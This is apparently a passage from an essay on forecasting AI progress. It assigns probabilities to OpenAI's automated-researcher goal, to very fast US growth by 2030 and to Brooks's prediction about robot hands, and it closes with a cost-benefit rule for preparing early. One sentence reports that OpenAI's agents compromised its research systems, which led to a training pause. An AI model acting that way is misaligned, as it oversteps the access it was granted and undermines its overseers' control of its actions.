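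Lifland and colleagues are much more confident. In November they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, which is a harder test than OpenAI's. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their forecasts deserve weight because they have graded themselves in public, but the dates are unstable. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved the date for another milestone, the automated programmer, earlier by over a year in one quarter. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows two of these forecasters moving their dates later during 2025 and earlier again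 in 2026.

Their forecast also assumes that nobody slows down on purpose. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI had already paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents compromised its research systems. But short restrictions may not delay much. When OpenAI limited work on one class of models in August, increased computing for other models offset about 85% of the cut.

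The recent-claims class gives a 31% chance of success, and the trend gives 26%. A starting estimate of 28%, with a one-in-ten chance that a deliberate slowdown prevents success, becomes 0.28 × 0.9, or about 25%. The chance that OpenAI will announce success by March 2028 is higher, perhaps 50%, because it will grade itself. Its definition of a research intern included tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It declared that goal met in September, but a month later its agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The declaration can be consistent with that result because the definition allowed for human direction.

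### Very fast economic growth in 2030

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared what 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff expected from AI. When they put the answers into an economic model, those of the median member of the public implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030 and those of the median staff member implied 17.1%, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

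Growth is easy to write criteria for:

*True if the official estimate of real US economic growth in 2030, as published at the end of 2031, is at least 17.1%.*

The US economy has grown that fast only in 1941 and 1942, while it was mobilising for war. Since 1985, growth has reached even 5.4% only once, in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Judging the claim by this history alone would assume that AI changes nothing, so the claim has to be split into parts.

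Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* illustrates what has to happen. The output figures below are from Brown (2026), *How AI might reshape the economy*, and all start from about $31 trillion in January 2026.

| Scenario | US output, January 2030 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $33.6 trillion | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 2.4% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 4.1% |
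| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 9.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and employers adopt it quickly (鲍, 2026, *Anthropic又发文*). Growth reaches 15% a year, still below the staff's figure of 17.1%. The staff's figure therefore requires at least three things: AI that can do nearly all knowledge work by about the end of 2028, employers who adopt it within a year or so, and an economy that responds even more strongly than in the extreme scenario.

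Suppose the chance for capability is 30%, which is below the 35% to 65% that Lifland and colleagues give for AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The estimate for adoption starts from the 13 *Deep Shift* thresholds, none of which was reached in time. A common way to avoid concluding that something is impossible is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 ÷ 15, or 7%. Rounding up to 10% allows for software spreading faster than most products. If both happen, suppose a 50% chance of growth above 17.1%, which is generous.

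0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1.5%

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Using the overall chance of rapid adoption instead would count the doubt about capability again.

| Assumptions | AI is capable in time | Employers adopt it in time | Growth of at least 17.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 10% | 1.5% |
| Slower AI progress | 5% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Lifland and colleagues' upper figure | 65% | 10% | 3% |
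| Much faster adoption | 30% | 40% | 6% |
| Lifland's upper figure and much faster adoption | 65% | 40% | 13% |

Raising adoption from 10% to 40% increases the answer more than accepting the boldest forecast of AI's abilities does. Anyone defending the 17.1% should therefore explain why companies will reorganise so quickly, which better test scores can't show.

Growth of 5.4% could also come from the substantial scenario. With the starting figures, the extreme scenario has a 3% chance. If the substantial scenario has a 20% chance, and growth passes 5.4% in 40% of such cases and in 3% of all the others, the total is:

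0.03 + 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.77 × 0.03 ≈ 13%

Doubling the chance of the substantial scenario raises this to 21%. So even the public's figure looks too high as a best guess, though it's a reasonable possibility.

Claims about jobs need more careful wording than claims about growth. The companies Anthropic interviewed described few layoffs but less hiring. Graders could therefore mark a forecast that AI will "eliminate" jobs as false if they count layoffs but true if they count vacancies, so the criteria should name an official statistic, such as the unemployment rate or employment in a particular occupation.

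### Robot hands beyond 2036

Sceptical claims need the same treatment. In March 2025, Brooks predicted that robots' "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also wrote that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so "pathetic" needs a definition. He gives useful examples of what people do easily, such as grasping things they can't see and handling several small objects in one hand.

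*False if, before 1 January 2036, customers are using at least 10,000 robots whose hands can do 18 of 20 everyday tasks, including those two, at half human speed or better and with no remote operator.*

Brooks wrote "deployable", so an excellent robot hand that exists only in a laboratory would not make his prediction false. For the prediction to fail, a laboratory would need to build such a hand by about the end of 2031, leaving four years for someone to make it cheap, durable and safe enough to sell.

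| Assumptions | Laboratory hand by the end of 2031 | In use within four more years | Chance that Brooks is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 30% | 85% |
| AI quickly solves robot control | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Hands prove as hard as he expects | 30% | 20% | 94% |

The 30% for deployment reflects the robotaxi companies' record. The 50% is little more than a guess, because the best reference classes disagree. AI beat most expectations at mathematics, but laundry-folding robots arrived later than researchers expected.

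Brooks has an unusual amount of experience with humanoid robots. He started building them in 1992, and a company he founded sold thousands of robots with human-like upper bodies. He thinks today's developers are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. His experience might also make him slow to recognise a new method that works. His largest clear mistake was about driverless taxis, which arrived in 46% of the time he had allowed. If he is wrong by the same proportion here, capable robot hands will be in use in about 2030. This is only one case, and by his own count he has been slightly too optimistic overall, so it justifies some doubt about his forecast, but not reversing it.

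The measured trends favour him. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical work tasks, though mostly in limited settings. Each year they become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. Nine more years at that rate would leave:

25% × 0.98<sup>9</sup> ≈ 21%

Robots would then be able to do 79% of physical tasks instead of 75%. Tripling the rate would give 86%. Cost is a larger obstacle, because robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. At past rates of price decline, reaching 10% would take 40 years. These figures cover all robots and do not measure dexterity, but nursing and general repair, which require it, are among the jobs where robots can do the least.

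The best evidence against Brooks is that general AI models are getting much better at controlling robots. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a set of robot tasks that people working with an AI model took 181 minutes to finish. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did all but one of them alone in under ten minutes. It failed to move a ball back to where it had started, which people had also found hard. Better software could make existing robot hands more useful, but it can't give them the strength or sense of touch they lack.

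Rejecting Brooks's claim would not make the opposite claims believable. He cites the head of a humanoid robot company, who said the robots would be in 10% of American homes, roughly 13 million, by 2030. That forecast could be far too high even if Brooks is wrong about hands by several years.

### Recording the answers

Someone who accepted the starting assumptions would record something like this on 5 December 2026.

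| Claim | Deadline | Probability | Range from other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents complete half of month-long research tasks unaided | March 2028 | 25% | 1% to 43% |
| US growth of at least 17.1% | 2030 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 13% |
| US growth of at least 5.4% | 2030 | 13% | Up to 21% or more |
| Robot hands in use remain far below human dexterity | January 2036 | 85% | 60% to 94% |

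The wide ranges are useful because they show which assumption two people should argue about. The record should include the assumptions as well as the result. If OpenAI misses its date because of a pause, for example, a grader will want to know whether the forecaster had allowed for one.

No single discount would have produced these answers. Doubling every timetable would move OpenAI's researcher to August 2030, a possible date, but it would also push Brooks's forecast for capable robot hands beyond 2046, making a sceptic's claim more extreme. Flat discounts also fail on past forecasts. Halving Goldman Sachs' headset forecast would still leave it 16 times too high. Halving Tractica's first forecast of AI software revenue would make it nine times too low instead of four and a half. Doubling the time that researchers allowed for AI to match the best Putnam entrants would give 2084 for something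 that happened in 2025.

### Two sets of current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates than the AI Futures Project does. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panellists forecast when most of them would agree that AGI exists. The strict definition requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

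The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

This doesn't contradict a 25% chance of an automated AI researcher by 2028, which concerns one occupation at one company. A single occupation that is hard to automate, or a panel slow to agree, could delay the panel's milestone for years. Still, the panel has probably underestimated AI's progress. In April and May 2026, its median expert predicted that AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, but Naam's indirect estimate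 was already over 26 hours in September. The panel's dates for such abilities should be earlier, but there is less reason to change its expectations for jobs that depend on judgement. In METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

In Anthropic's survey, much of the disagreement between staff and the public about the economy seems to come from different views of what AI will be able to do and how much time it saves. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while employed members of the public expected 28%. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of the public. The two groups seem to agree on how AI would affect the job market. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher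 unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

Both groups could be right about themselves. Anthropic's staff do a lot of programming and research, where AI helps most, so their expectations are poor evidence about a nurse's job. They also have a financial interest in AI's success, but they see new models before anyone else. In August, 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Three months later, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but a grader who accepted equally important work in other fields could already mark that prediction correct.

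### Acting before the date is certain

A low probability of early arrival can still justify preparing. The simplest rule is to prepare if:

probability > cost of preparing ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose a state could spend $2 million on a plan to pay unemployment benefits to many more office workers than usual, and the plan would prevent $500 million of hardship if AI suddenly replaced them. The plan is worth making if the probability of that happening is above 0.4%, and the starting assumptions give the extreme scenario a 3% probability. Suppose the state could instead prevent the same $500 million of harm by closing half its accountancy courses, at a cost of $300 million if employers still needed the graduates. Closing them would make sense only if the probability were above about 60%.

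The same forecast can therefore justify one action but not another. Hospitals that stopped training radiologists after Hinton's 2016 remark would have been short of staff, but studying how radiologists might work with AI would have taken few resources. Reversible measures that need few resources are worth taking even when a forecast is unlikely to come true, while measures that are permanent or need many resources should usually wait for better evidence.

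Waiting is also risky when preparation is slow. If a safety rule takes two years to write and enforce, a government that waits until an automated AI researcher looks more likely than not could easily be too late, since March 2028 is only sixteen months away. This is the best argument for the rules Pachocki wants. A long pause in AI development, which Lifland and colleagues favour, would mean giving up far more than writing rules would, so justifying it requires either a higher probability of harm or a larger harm to prevent.

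The rule is also easy to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any precaution by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The estimate of the harm prevented therefore needs as much scrutiny as the date. That estimate should be low for a precaution that probably wouldn't work, however large the danger is.
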